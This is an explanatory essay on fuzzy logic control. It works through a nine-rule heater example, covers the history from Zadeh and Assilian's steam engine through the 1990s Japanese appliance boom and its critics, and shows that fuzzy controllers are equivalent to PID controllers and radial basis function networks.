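# Fuzzy control and the claim that a readable system is a safe one

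## How a fuzzy controller turns worded rules into an action

Fuzzy control runs machines using rules written in words, such as "if the temperature is a little low and still falling, raise the heat". A computer gives each word a numerical meaning, works out how well each rule fits the latest measurements, and combines the matching rules into one command to the machine. The method dates from the early 1970s. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) lists applications to trains, container cranes, lifts, car transmissions, water treatment and nuclear reactors.

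An operator with no training in control theory can read such rules and agree or disagree with them. Whether that is a reason to trust a fuzzy controller more depends on how the controller turns the rules into an action.

Like most automatic controllers, a fuzzy controller works by feedback. A sensor measures, say, the temperature of a tank. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, which gives the error, and adjusts the heater accordingly. The next measurement shows what the adjustment did, and the cycle starts again. The standard industrial device for this job is the PID controller, which computes its order from the present error, the accumulated sum of past errors and the error's rate of change:

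order = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The first term pushes harder the further the machine is from its target. The second grows as long as an error persists, so it removes the small steady shortfall that the first tends to leave. The third reduces the push when the error is shrinking fast. Engineers choose the three constants from a mathematical model of the machine or by trial on the machine itself. If they choose badly, the system can become unstable, so that after a disturbance it drifts or swings ever wider instead of returning to its target.

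A PID controller is compact and well understood, but its three constants mean little to a boiler operator. Fuzzy control starts from rules stated in the operator's own words.

### Fuzzy sets and worded rules

The mathematics came from Lotfi Zadeh, a systems theorist at Berkeley. A number either belongs to an ordinary set or does not. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) let things belong by degree, from 0 to 1. One of his examples was the class of numbers much greater than 1, in which he gave 5 a membership of 0.01, 10 a membership of 0.2, 100 a membership of 0.95, and 500 full membership. The curve that assigns these degrees is the membership function. Zadeh called his figures precise but subjective, meaning that somebody has to pick them. They are not probabilities, because the number 10 is known exactly and only the phrase "much greater" is vague.

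A linguistic term is a word attached to a fuzzy set. As an example, a draft standard for fuzzy control from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) defined "warm" as having membership 0 at 17.5 degrees, 1 at 20 degrees, and 0 again at 22.5 degrees, with straight lines between these points. A reading of 19 degrees then has a membership of 0.6 in "warm".

Eight years after the first paper, Zadeh's *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) showed how to reason with such terms. Zadeh wrote relations as statements of the form "if x is small then y is large", and gave a way to calculate a conclusion when x only partly fits "small". He had economics, medicine and psychology in mind more than machines. He argued that as a system grows more complex, statements about it eventually cannot be both precise and significant. He pointed out that the theory itself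 is exact, and that imprecision enters when people apply it. Likewise, once the designer of a fuzzy controller has fixed the words, the curves and the arithmetic, the same inputs always produce the same command.

A controller's full list of if-then rules is called its rule base. Lee describes three operations alongside it. Fuzzification turns a measurement into degrees of membership. Inference works out how strongly each rule applies and what it contributes. Defuzzification turns the combined results into one number that a motor or heater can use.

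### A heater with nine rules

In an invented example, a heater keeps a tank at a fixed target temperature. The controller has two inputs. The error e is the target minus the measured temperature and runs from −10 to 10 degrees. The error's rate of change d runs from −1 to 1 degree a minute. The tank is too cold when e is positive and is getting warmer when d is negative.

Each input has three terms, "negative", "zero" and "positive", with triangular membership functions that peak at the bottom, middle and top of the range. Between two peaks, one term fades out as the next fades in, so the degrees always add up to 1. The nine rules order a change in heater power, in percentage points of full power:

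| | d negative (warming) | d zero (steady) | d positive (cooling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e negative (too hot)** | −100 | −50 | 0 |
| **e zero (on target)** | −50 | 0 | +50 |
| **e positive (too cold)** | 0 | +50 | +100 |

Anyone can check these rules against common sense. If the tank is too cold and cooling, the controller raises the power as far as possible. If it is too cold but already warming, the controller leaves the power alone. The number in each rule is 50 times the sum of its two signs, counting "negative" as −1, "zero" as 0 and "positive" as +1.

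Now suppose the tank is 4 degrees too cold and warming at half a degree a minute, so that e = 4 and d = −0.5. An error of 4 lies four tenths of the way from the peak of "zero" to the peak of "positive". It is therefore "zero" to the degree 0.6 and "positive" to the degree 0.4. The rate of −0.5 lies halfway between two peaks and is "negative" to the degree 0.5 and "zero" to the degree 0.5. All other degrees are nil, which leaves four rules that apply at all. To get a rule's weight, the controller multiplies the degrees of its two conditions. (Multiplying is one way of reading the word "and"; other readings give other weights.)

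| Rule | Fit of e | Fit of d | Weight | Order | Weight × order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On target, warming | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −50 | −15 |
| On target, steady | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Too cold, warming | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Too cold, steady | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +50 | +10 |

Defuzzification here is a weighted average. The controller adds up the last column and divides by the sum of the weights, which is 1, to get −5. Although the tank is 4 degrees too cold, the controller lowers the heater setting by five points because the tank is warming fast enough to overshoot.

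The example has a further property that the table of rules does not bring out. Because the degrees add up to 1 and the orders follow the sum of the signs, the whole calculation collapses, everywhere in the stated range, to

change in power = 5e + 50d

With e = 4 and d = −0.5, the formula gives 20 − 25, or −5 again. The controller adds each change to the power already set, so over many cycles the 5e part builds up in proportion to the accumulated error, and the 50d part in proportion to the present error. That makes it a PID controller without the rate-of-change term, a common type known as PI. The nine rules and the one-line formula describe the same controller. If the designer shifts the peak of a triangle or alters one of the nine orders, they no longer match, and the controller starts to respond more sharply in some regions than in others. Being able to shape the response this way is much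 of what a designer gains from using rules.

Fuzzy controllers come in two main forms, which differ in what follows the word "then". A Mamdani controller uses words in both the condition and the conclusion, as in "if too cold and steady, then raise the power a little", where "a little" has its own membership function. The controller cuts each conclusion's curve off at the weight of its rule, overlays the cut curves, and takes one number from the combined shape, such as its highest point or its centre. A Takagi-Sugeno controller keeps words in the condition but puts a formula in the conclusion, as in "if too cold and steady, then change the power by 6e + 40d". It then averages the formulas' results, using the rules' weights. The heater's rules fit both forms, since a fixed order of +50 is both a worded conclusion narrowed to a single value and a constant formula.

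Worded conclusions suit a designer writing down what an operator does, while formulas are easier to connect to a mathematical model of the machine. *Fuzzy control turns 50* traces a shift over the decades from designs based on human reasoning to designs based on models. *Fuzzy Control Systems*, a review by Nguyen, Taniguchi and colleagues, concentrates on the model-based kind.

### The steam engine

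The first fuzzy controller to run a real machine came out of an attempt to reproduce a finding about learning machines. Brian Gaines, a British researcher, had found that they did better if he first "primed" them with verbal instructions. Gaines, who later examined Sedrak Assilian's thesis, recalls in *Living in an Uncertain Universe* that Abe Mamdani of Queen Mary College in London set Assilian, his student, the task of reproducing this on real equipment in 1971.

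The college's workshop built a model steam engine with a boiler for the experiment. Assilian's 1974 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, describes a heater with 32 power steps and a throttle with ten positions. A small computer read the boiler pressure and engine speed and could adjust both controls every ten seconds. The plant was meant to be hard to control, with heat and throttle each affecting both pressure and speed, and the engine responding differently in different parts of its range.

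The learning controllers taught by a person settled on a policy far too slowly or not at all. Assilian attributed this partly to fatigue, but more to the difficulty people have in turning a strategy they can state in words into consistent numerical actions. *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985) reports that controllers starting from nothing also failed to learn before the engine ran out of water.

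So Assilian used Zadeh's method to write down what he would do at the controls. He described the pressure error, the speed error and their rates of change in terms such as "positive big" and "negative small", and wrote 22 rules, half for the heater and half for the throttle. One rule makes a large cut in heat when the pressure is far above target and not already falling quickly. For "and", he took the smaller of the two degrees, whereas the heater example multiplies them. He then chose the action at the peak of the combined shape, whereas the heater example takes an average.

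On the first run, the pressure rose to its target well but then drifted around it. Using a monitoring program that printed the rules behind every action, Assilian traced the problem to three heater rules. The main one ordered no change in heat when the pressure was close to target and moving slowly or not at all. "Moving slowly" included moving slowly away, so the pressure could drift off while the controller did nothing. The other two, meant to bring the pressure back once it had strayed, were too weak. Two throttle rules corrected against any fast approach to the target speed, which sometimes left the speed stuck just short of the target or just beyond it. Assilian narrowed the first heater rule, strengthened the two weak ones, added four more and deleted the two throttle rules, leaving 24 rules in total. He changed the rules rather than the membership functions, reasoning that altering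 the meaning of one word would affect every rule that used it.

The revised controller held both pressure and speed well. Gaines and Shaw write that the rules compared favourably with a PID controller tuned for optimum performance. Assilian is more modest in his thesis, where he found it hard to choose between his best fuzzy result and his best conventional one. That conventional controller was a version of PI control with a single setting, which he had adjusted on the running engine. He had tried the full PID controller only with constants calculated from a rough model, and expected that adjustment would have improved it. The fairer reading is that the fuzzy controller did about as well as a simple, well-tuned conventional one. That was still a striking result for a page or two of common-sense rules and one round of corrections. Mamdani and Assilian write in *An Experiment in Linguistic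 Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999) that it was far better than they had expected.

In 1975 Gaines replaced fuzzy logic with a logic of probability, kept Assilian's worded rules, and obtained the same control policy, which showed that the policy did not require fuzzy logic. Mamdani accepted this, and as late as 2009 he was warning that the success of fuzzy control did not prove fuzzy logic correct. The controller had worked because it used a person's knowledge, put into words and then corrected on the machine. Industry took notice quickly. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (1976), the proceedings of a workshop that Mamdani and Gaines organised, already contained some eight papers on fuzzy control that grew out of the steam engine work.

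### From readable to safe

To trust a controller because its rules are readable is to rely on several claims at once, each resting on the one before:

1. A person can read the rules.
2. Reading them tells that person what the controller will do.
3. Knowing what the controller will do tells how the whole machine will behave.
4. That behaviour is safe.
5. An outsider can confirm it.

The heater's nine rules and the steam engine's 24 are readable, but predicting the controller's output from them is harder. At an error of 4 degrees, two of the heater's four active rules specify no change, one specifies a cut and one a rise. The formula shows that the combined output changes from a rise to a cut once the tank warms faster than 0.4 degrees a minute. That figure comes from the triangles, the multiplication and the averaging, so a reader who has only the wording of the rules would have to guess it.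 Lee gives a long list of such choices behind the words and adds that in 1990 no systematic procedure existed for designing a fuzzy controller.

Even a complete account of a controller's rules doesn't show whether the system will be stable, because stability also depends on the machine being controlled. A cut of five points may be right for a small tank that responds within seconds. In a large tank, where heat takes ten minutes to reach the sensor, the same orders could arrive too late each time and set the temperature swinging. In the early case of the steam engine, the designer had written every rule himself and knew the engine well from months of tests, yet he found the drifting pressure by running the engine. He left formal analysis of stability to future work.

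A controller can also control well without being safe. It can hold a boiler steady at a pressure too high for the boiler to withstand, or work correctly until a sensor fails. None of Assilian's rules mentioned the water level, and he did not rely on them to prevent an accident. Separate routines in the computer could shut the system down if the water fell too low or the pressure rose too high, and a level detector with its own circuit protected the heaters from burning out in a dry boiler.

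The steam engine controller had very little outside confirmation. Assilian wrote the rules, chose the meanings of the words, ran the tests, read the printouts and judged the result. That was enough for a model engine in a college laboratory. But a railway or a hospital has to satisfy people who did not build the controller, and they would need to know what to examine besides the rules.

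## How fuzzy control was promoted and what was promised

Many owners of fuzzy controllers never saw the rules inside them. They bought the controllers in washing machines, cameras or vacuum cleaners, often in Japan around 1990, when the word "fuzzy" helped sell appliances. Makers promised many things in their brochures and talks from those years, and readable rules ranked low among them.

### The Japanese boom

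Hitachi and Fuji Electric began working on fuzzy control around 1980, for trains and water treatment. Other companies took notice in 1987, when the Sendai subway opened with fuzzy-controlled trains and Tokyo hosted the field's world congress. In *Industrial Applications and Education on Fuzzy Systems in Japan*, Hirota counted 20 industrial applications in Japan in August 1986, 50 in June 1987, 100 in August 1988 and 124 in March 1989.

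Government money followed in 1989, when the trade ministry and a consortium of companies set up the Laboratory for International Fuzzy Engineering Research (LIFE) to run for six years. Kahaner and Klir (1991), in *Fuzzy Logic (George Klir report)*, put its budget at about 40 million dollars and its membership at 48 companies. Its 25 researchers aimed to build, among other things, a system to predict exchange rates and a home robot that would understand its owner's intentions.

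Several makers had already put fuzzy control into air conditioners and cameras, but most buyers had not noticed. Matsushita, the company behind the Panasonic brand, changed that on 1 February 1990 with a washing machine whose name meant roughly "Beloved Wife Day Fuzzy". It printed "fuzzy" on the front panel, hired a famous actress and repeated the word in its television commercials. Few Japanese knew the English word, so Matsushita could give it a favourable meaning with a slogan that translates as "clever fuzzy".

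*Fuzzy Home Appliances and Neuro-Fuzzy Home Appliances Produced by Matsushita Electric Industrial* (Fujiwara, Wakami and Hayashi, 2018) is an account by three of the engineers involved. The machine was an immediate hit, rivals brought out fuzzy appliances, and "fuzzy" won a national prize for new words in 1990. Some sellers put the label on goods that had nothing to do with fuzzy theory. After consumer groups objected, the manufacturers agreed on technical conditions for using it. The engineers estimate that Japanese companies developed between 500 and 1,000 fuzzy products in the 1990s and held about 1,000 patents, a fifth of the world total. They attribute the success partly to the bubble economy, in which newly rich households wanted an appliance their neighbours didn't have.

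Some of the figures from the boom reflected hopes more than business. OMRON, a maker of industrial controls, boasted of 700 patent applications in *Clearly Fuzzy* (1993), a promotional booklet built around an interview from February 1991. Hagemann, a German researcher based in Tokyo, visited the company the following month and reported in *Fuzzy at OMRON Corp* (1991) that none of its fuzzy patent applications had yet become a registered patent. Fuzzy products made up only 0.5% of OMRON's 1990 sales, or less than 2 billion yen, and the company planned to sell 100 billion yen's worth in 1994.

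The Matsushita washing machine is a good example of what buyers got. An infrared light shines through the drain pipe onto a detector, which measures how cloudy the water is. Mud comes off clothes quickly and grease slowly, so the time the water takes to reach its cloudiest indicates the kind of dirt, and the final cloudiness indicates the amount. The engineers wrote six rules based on tests by people skilled at laundry. One rule sets a very long wash if the water clouds slowly and ends up very cloudy.

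The washing machine's cheap processor was too slow for the fuzzy calculation, and Matsushita refused to pay for a better one. The engineers therefore used the rules to work out the answers in advance and stored only the resulting numbers in the machine, which looked up a washing time in a table. They worried that this might no longer count as fuzzy control and asked Zadeh, who told them it unquestionably did.

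### Selling it in the United States

Kahaner and Klir judged the United States to be far behind Japan, and also behind China and the Soviet Union. American vendors used Japan's lead in their marketing. Togai InfraLogic sold fuzzy chips and software under the slogan "Artificial intelligence on a chip". At a workshop in November 1990 its founder, Togai (1990), showed a list of about two dozen Japanese companies that were using or developing fuzzy products, from Canon to Nippon Steel. The European chip maker SGS-Thomson began a 30-million-dollar research programme and, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, expected a billion-dollar market by 1995.

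Companies that sold finished goods to Americans were more careful with the word "fuzzy". The 1994 Honda Accord had a fuzzy controller in its automatic transmission, but the brochures called it "grade logic", as Elkan (1994) noted in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. An engineer who designed fuzzy systems told the magazine columnist Bob Pease that most of his recent clients had forbidden him to discuss his work. According to Pease's *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow (Part III)?*, half of these clients feared that competitors would learn how well it performed, and the other half feared that customers would find out the clients were using fuzzy logic at all.

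OMRON's head of fuzzy business accepted that the name "fuzzy" led people to doubt the products' reliability. Zadeh had suggested that Matsushita use "Hi-MIQ" instead, for "high machine IQ", but the company did not adopt it.

### The promises

Promoters of fuzzy control said it needed no mathematical model. Bart Kosko, an American promoter of the method, wrote in *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory* (1990) that fuzzy systems can control with only "partial descriptions of system behavior". OMRON argued that turning human experience into a formula was "very difficult, perhaps impossible". A designer can write rules without writing equations, but still has to know how the machine behaves, as Assilian did with his steam engine.

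Promoters said that fuzzy controllers could be designed quickly. Togai's evidence was an air conditioner from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, first designed in April 1988 and put into production in October 1989. C. Vibet, a French professor quoted by Pease, went much further and wrote that any technician could grasp the basic principles "in few minutes" and apply them successfully. At Matsushita, one engineer needed about a week to write nine rough rules that swung a pendulum upright, but the washing machine took many trips between two laboratories to settle the number of rules and the membership functions. The company later found that it could not turn its experts' know-how into rules through interviews and questionnaires.

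OMRON wrote that fuzzy controllers gave the Sendai subway "smooth braking and acceleration" and that the driver only had to push the start button.

In slides, Togai promised better "quality & robustness" and recommended fuzzy logic for problems that were nonlinear, changed over time or were hard to define. (A system is nonlinear if, for instance, doubling the push does not double the response.) Togai reported that the air conditioner heated and cooled five times as fast, kept the temperature twice as stable and used 24% less power.

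**Rules that operators can read.** OMRON put this most directly, describing fuzzy control as "easy to understand by the machine operator or others".

OMRON came closest to promising that non-programmers could check the rules when it said that an operator "can easily interpret the effect or outcome of each rule". That promise covers one rule at a time, but the heater in the earlier example blended four rules to reach a single order. OMRON did not say that an operator could find the mistakes in a rule base by reading through it. Vibet's technician was supposed to build controllers, not inspect them.

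### The dispute over comparisons

Pease was an engineer at National Semiconductor, which sold a product combining fuzzy logic with neural networks. In *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow?* (May 1993), he complained that promoters kept comparing fuzzy control with conventional controllers that no competent engineer would build. He had read that an ordinary controller would make a subway train lurch and brake all the way to the station, and he pointed out that electric trains had run smoothly since the 1890s. He challenged readers to send him a working fuzzy system and its conventional rival, including the sensors and motors, so he could build both.

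Pease reported in *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow (Part II)?* that nobody had sent him an example of fuzzy control that he could reproduce. This is weak evidence against the method because, as he acknowledged, the good designers might have been too busy, and some were under orders to keep quiet.

His point about sensors was stronger. He asked how much of any improvement in fuzzy washing machines and vacuum cleaners was due to the fuzzy logic and how much to the new sensors. Matsushita's washing machine is a good example. Earlier machines set the washing time from the load size alone, while the new one could also measure the dirt. Almost any sensible method would have improved with that information. Hirota, an enthusiast, listed the extra sensors among the reasons fuzzy goods cost more.

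Pease recalled in *What's All This Refrigerator Stuff, Anyhow?* that a radio report had credited fuzzy logic with making a Whirlpool refrigerator three times as efficient. Danny Abramovitch of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories collected the published figures for a talk, *Some Crisp Thoughts on Fuzzy Logic* (1994). The refrigerator was 29% more efficient than the 1993 government standard required, but Whirlpool had started from a model that already beat the standard by about 20%. A Whirlpool engineer put the saving from fuzzy logic at 3.5% "in some cases".

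Abramovitch also gave reasons why fuzzy products so often did improve. Sensors and microprocessors had become cheap, so makers could add feedback to rice cookers and washing machines that had never had it. The new controllers also took measurements very frequently relative to how fast the machines changed. A controller that measures often can work with a crude model of the machine, because it corrects each small error before it grows. Of the causes he listed, Abramovitch attributed only the gradual blending between rules to fuzzy logic. He compared crediting fuzzy logic with the rest to baking one potato in an ordinary oven and another in a microwave oven with a fuzzy controller, then concluding that fuzzy logic cooks faster.

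The Mitsubishi air conditioner fits this account less well, because Togai said that it needed fewer sensors than the older model. But his slides give too little detail about the older model to show what caused the gains. To separate the causes, Abramovitch proposed keeping the machine, sensors, sampling rate and processor the same, changing only the program, and then comparing the errors and the length of the code. He had never seen a direct comparison that met these conditions. Assilian's steam engine trials had come closer than most, and they produced no clear winner.

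In an interview with Woehr (1994), *Lotfi Visions Part 2*, Zadeh said that fuzzy logic had no competition for some problems, such as driving a car across a road junction, because people can describe what they do only in loose terms. The computer scientist William Kahan, who joined the conversation, replied that he could design a robot car to cross a junction by conventional means.

Elkan made a related criticism. He argued that fuzzy controllers succeed because they have few rules, no long chains of reasoning and numbers that engineers can tune, and that other rule-based methods could share these features. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that fuzzy controllers need few rules because each fuzzy set covers a wide range of values and the controller interpolates between them. Berenji's point about fuzzy sets is fair, but he did not show that a different way of blending rules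 would do worse. Gaines had already reproduced the steam engine's control policy without fuzzy logic.

The sceptics also conceded that fuzzy control had some merits. Pease accepted that it had real advantages for nonlinear machines, and called it "perfectly plausible" that an adequate fuzzy controller might be easier to program, although some engineers he knew disagreed. Abramovitch thought fuzzy control was more useful than its detractors claimed, especially for replacing a human operator whose rules already existed. The dispute therefore badly weakened the claim that fuzzy control inherently performed better, but not the claim that it was convenient for the designer.

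### Where readability and safety came in

Readability was a minor selling point during the boom. OMRON listed it last of three advantages, after running many local rules in parallel and expressing an expert's knowledge easily. On readability, Togai's slides had only the phrase "simple knowledge representation". Inside Matsushita, two engineers told colleagues that rules made a controller's structure easy to understand, but they kept hearing that the method had no track record. Showing the swinging pendulum to the company's directors won far more support.

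Readability mattered more once fuzzy control was compared with neural networks, which learn from examples. Matsushita soon used neural networks to adjust the fuzzy rules in its appliances. Fujiwara and colleagues say the combination was appealing partly because people can read fuzzy rules but not what a neural network has learned.

Neither OMRON nor Togai argued that a controller was safe because people could read its rules. OMRON at most implied it, since an operator who understands what a rule does might notice a bad one. When the interviewer raised the doubts about the word "fuzzy", OMRON's manager listed demanding users, including nuclear power plants and NASA. Zadeh, speaking of the lives at stake on the Sendai subway, pointed to its long programme of simulations and test runs.

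Zadeh also told Woehr that each fuzzy rule casts a weighted vote, so "if one rule is wrong, it will not affect the whole thing". He cited a demonstration in which a pendulum stayed balanced after its designer switched off two of the seven rules. Kahan called this wishful thinking and suggested that the pendulum might have had more rules than it needed. He also objected that fuzzy systems average contradictory information, which leaves designers with no incentive to resolve the contradiction.

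The nine-rule heater gives both men some support. Suppose a typing error changes the order for "on target, steady" from 0 to +50. When the tank is exactly on target and steady, no other rule applies, so the controller raises the power by the full 50 points. As the tank overheats, the "too hot, steady" rule begins to offset this with its order of −50. The two orders cancel out when each rule has a weight of 0.5, which happens 5 degrees above the target. If the tank settles, it settles there. The heater keeps working, as Zadeh would expect, but at the wrong temperature.

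A person reading the rule table would have a good chance of catching that error, because raising the power makes no sense when the tank is already on target. This is a better reason to want readable rules than any OMRON or Togai gave in their sales material.

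## What the words of a rule leave undecided

A reader of the heater's nine rules can spot one that adjusts the heat in the wrong direction, but the wording alone does not determine what the controller will do between the clear cases, so two engineers can implement the same nine rules and end up with controllers that behave differently.

### One rule table, several heaters

In the worked example, the temperature was 4 degrees below target and rising by half a degree a minute. The error counted as 0.6 "on target" and 0.4 "too cold", and the rate as 0.5 "warming" and 0.5 "steady". The controller cut the power by five points.

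If the designer instead reads "and" as Assilian did for the steam engine, taking the smaller of the two degrees, the two "on target" rules have a weight of 0.5 each and the two "too cold" rules 0.4 each. The weighted orders still add up to −5 (−25 + 20), but the weights now add up to 1.8, so the average is about −2.8 and the cut is smaller by nearly half.

Lee's *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* lists four operations of this kind, including minimum and product. A third, the bounded product, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, counting a negative result as 0. With it, both "too cold" rules drop out and the heater cuts the power by 25 points. The fourth, the drastic product, gives 0 unless one of the two degrees is 1. With it, no rule would apply at this reading, and the weighted average would be undefined.

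Changing the membership functions can reverse the controller's order as well as change its size. In the original design, an error counts as fully "too cold" only at 10 degrees. Another engineer might reasonably say that a tank 5 degrees below target is already fully too cold, and move the peak of that triangle to 5. An error of 4 degrees is then "too cold" to the degree 0.8 and "on target" to the degree 0.2. With multiplication and averaging as before, the controller raises the power by 15 points instead of cutting it by 5.

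A smaller shift can have a lasting effect. If the designer puts the peak of "on target" at an error of 1 degree instead of 0, the wording of the rule table stays the same, but the order at the same reading becomes −8.3. The tank also settles 1 degree too cold, because that is where the controller stops changing the power.

The designer also has to choose how to defuzzify. Instead of averaging, the controller can pick the order with the most support, which is close to what Assilian did when he took the peak of the combined shape. At this reading, the orders −50 and 0 have equal support, and taking their midpoint gives −25. If the tank warms slightly more slowly, at 0.49 degrees a minute, the controller leaves the power unchanged. At 0.51 degrees a minute, it cuts the power by 50 points. The weighted average moves only from −4.5 to −5.5 between the same two readings.

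| Design, with the same nine rules | Change in power |
|---|---|
| Product for "and", weighted average | −5 |
| Minimum for "and" | −2.8 |
| Bounded product for "and" | −25 |
| "Too cold" peaks at 5 degrees | +15 |
| "On target" peaks at 1 degree too cold | −8.3 |
| Best-supported order instead of average | −25 |

The nine rules fix the output at nine points. At each point, the reading falls exactly on the peak of one triangle for the error and one for the rate, so a single rule applies with full weight, and all of these ways of reading "and" and of defuzzifying give the order written in that rule. The membership functions determine where the points lie, and the arithmetic determines the output between them, where the tank spends nearly all its time.

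Lee describes the definitions of the words in a rule as "subjectively defined and based on experience and engineering judgment". Lee notes that rounding also matters, since a controller that sorts its measurements into steps of five units is twice as sensitive to them as one that uses steps of ten.

Equal triangles like the heater's are popular in theoretical work because they are easy to analyse. *Theoretical analysis of a fuzzy-logic controller with unequally spaced triangular membership functions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 1999) reports that most practical controllers use unequal ones. Engineers usually make the triangles narrower near the target so that the controller responds more finely there. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme in which one number, the shrinking factor, controls the positions of all the peaks. On a scale from 0 to 1 with three terms above zero, equal spacing puts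 the peaks at 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A shrinking factor of 0.7 moves the first two to 0.16 and 0.47, but the terms keep the same names. Chen and colleagues also warn that designing by trial and error sometimes leaves the engineer with "a black box".

### When the rules amount to a formula

The original heater follows the formula u = 5e + 50d, where u is the change in power. To prove this, let i be the sign of a rule's first condition (−1, 0 or +1) and j the sign of its second. Let wᵢ be the degree to which the error fits term i, and vⱼ the degree to which the rate fits term j.

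In this design, the degrees for each input add up to 1:

Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ vⱼ = 1

Because the triangles have straight sides and evenly spaced peaks, the degrees multiplied by their signs give back the input on a scale from −1 to 1:

Σ i wᵢ = e/10 and Σ j vⱼ = d

Each rule has the weight wᵢvⱼ and the order 50(i + j). The nine weights add up to (Σ wᵢ)(Σ vⱼ) = 1, so the average needs no division, and

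u = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ × 50(i + j)

= 50 (Σ i wᵢ)(Σ vⱼ) + 50 (Σ wᵢ)(Σ j vⱼ)

= 50 × e/10 + 50 × d

= 5e + 50d

A formula with one term for the present error and one for its rate of change is an ordinary proportional-derivative (PD) controller. The heater works as a proportional-integral (PI) controller only because it adds each result to the power already set.

Jantzen (1998), in *Tuning Of Fuzzy PID Controllers*, turned this equivalence into a design method. The method requires triangles that cross at a degree of 0.5, multiplication for "and", a rule for every combination of terms, orders equal to the sum of the peak positions, and a weighted average. Jantzen used a standard recipe to tune a conventional PID controller for a simulated process, then transferred its three constants to a fuzzy controller built this way, which handled the accumulated error separately. The two controllers responded identically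 to a change of target and to a disturbance. Jantzen recommended starting from such a copy and then changing the rules or the curves to suit the machine.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Buckley, in *Linear Fuzzy Controller*, showed how to construct a fuzzy controller that gives exactly the same control as a given PID controller. An engineer can therefore restate the PID controller's three constants as readable rules without changing what the machine does.

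With the minimum for "and", the weights no longer add up to 1 and the single formula breaks down. For a tank that is too cold and warming, it becomes

u = (5e + 50d) / (1 + 2m)

where m is the smallest of the four degrees in play. At the usual reading m is 0.4, so the controller divides both constants by 1.8, and they fall from 5 and 50 to about 2.8 and 28. If the tank is still 4 degrees too cold but warming at only 0.1 degrees a minute, m is 0.1 and the constants are about 4.2 and 42. The controller is still a PI controller, but its constants change with the reading. Nobody chose this variation by writing a rule. It comes with the decision to take the smaller degree.

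Ying, Siler and Buckley proved in 1990 that the simplest nonlinear fuzzy controller is equivalent to a nonlinear PI controller. *Fuzzy Control Theory*, a conference abstract by Ying, gave a version for PID control, in which all three constants vary with the error and how the error is changing. Replacing only the nonlinear defuzzification method with a linear one turned the controller into an ordinary PID controller. In Ying's computer simulations, the nonlinear fuzzy controller and a PID controller performed almost equally well on a linear process, but the fuzzy controller did much better on some nonlinear processes.

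In *A Fuzzy Controller with Nonlinear Control Rules*, Ying then extended the analysis to controllers with any number of terms and any pattern of rules. He split the output into a staircase, which has a fixed level for each block of readings between neighbouring peaks, and a PI-like correction within each block, with constants that vary from place to place. As the designer adds terms, the blocks shrink and the correction disappears. If the rules also follow a simple additive pattern like the heater's, the staircase approaches an ordinary linear PI controller, even when "and" is computed as the minimum. So the choice of arithmetic matters most when there are few rules, which is also when the rules are easiest to read.

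Ying concluded that fuzzy controllers are in general "nonfuzzy nonlinear controllers", which engineers can study with existing theory. Being nonlinear does not make them better or worse than other controllers. Chen and Kuo (1995) found that the best performance of a simple fuzzy controller described by Siler and Ying was not necessarily better than that of a conventional linear PI controller.

Abramovitch similarly argued that fuzzy logic translates an existing control law, usually one in an operator's head, into rules, and does not generate the law itself.

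### A fuzzy system that is also a neural network

Researchers found a similar equivalence with a neural network, the kind of model that Matsushita's engineers contrasted with readable fuzzy rules. In a radial basis function network, a simple neural network, each unit responds most strongly to one combination of inputs, called its centre. The response fades with distance from the centre along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Each unit also has a constant, and the network's output is the average or sum of these constants, weighted by the units' responses.

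Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, proved that such a network and a fuzzy system can compute the same function. They set five conditions:

1. The network has as many units as the fuzzy system has if-then rules.
2. The output of each rule is a constant.
3. The membership functions within each rule are Gaussian functions with the same variance, that is, the same width.
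4. The fuzzy system uses multiplication to compute each rule's weight.
5. The network and the fuzzy system use the same method, either weighted average or weighted sum, to compute their overall outputs.

The third and fourth conditions do most of the work. If a rule has two conditions, with bell curves centred on c₁ and c₂ and a common width σ, multiplying the two degrees gives

exp(−(x₁ − c₁)²/σ²) × exp(−(x₂ − c₂)²/σ²) = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²]/σ²)

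The right-hand side depends only on how far the reading (x₁, x₂) is from the point (c₁, c₂). It equals the response of a network unit centred at that point.

To make the heater meet these conditions, the designer must rescale the error to run from −1 to 1, like the rate, and replace the triangles with bell curves of equal width that cross at a degree of 0.5. With these changes, the controller cuts the power by 6.9 points at the usual reading. An operator can read one of its rules as "if the tank is too cold and steady, raise the power by 50". A neural network engineer can write the same rule as a unit with centre (1, 0) and constant 50. People may call the controller transparent when they see the first version and opaque when they see the second, although both versions change the power by the same amount at every reading.

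Readable rules can constrain a system as well as name its parts. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, pointed out that most fuzzy systems use each word in several rules. The heater's "too cold", for example, appears in three. This sharing forces the centres of the equivalent network onto a regular grid, but an ordinary learning method moves each centre separately.

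Andersen and colleagues worked through an example in which four rules with four membership functions are converted into a network. Once training has shifted the units, converting the network back into rules requires eight membership functions. A word such as "hot" would then have two definitions for the same input, which they thought most people would find confusing.

They therefore argued that the equivalence needs a sixth condition: each membership function must belong to only one rule. Few fuzzy systems meet this condition, so they also proposed an alternative. The network may give each input its own width, but its centres must stay on a grid, and units on the same grid line must share the width for that input. Training can then move a whole grid line, which changes the meaning of one word in every rule that uses it.

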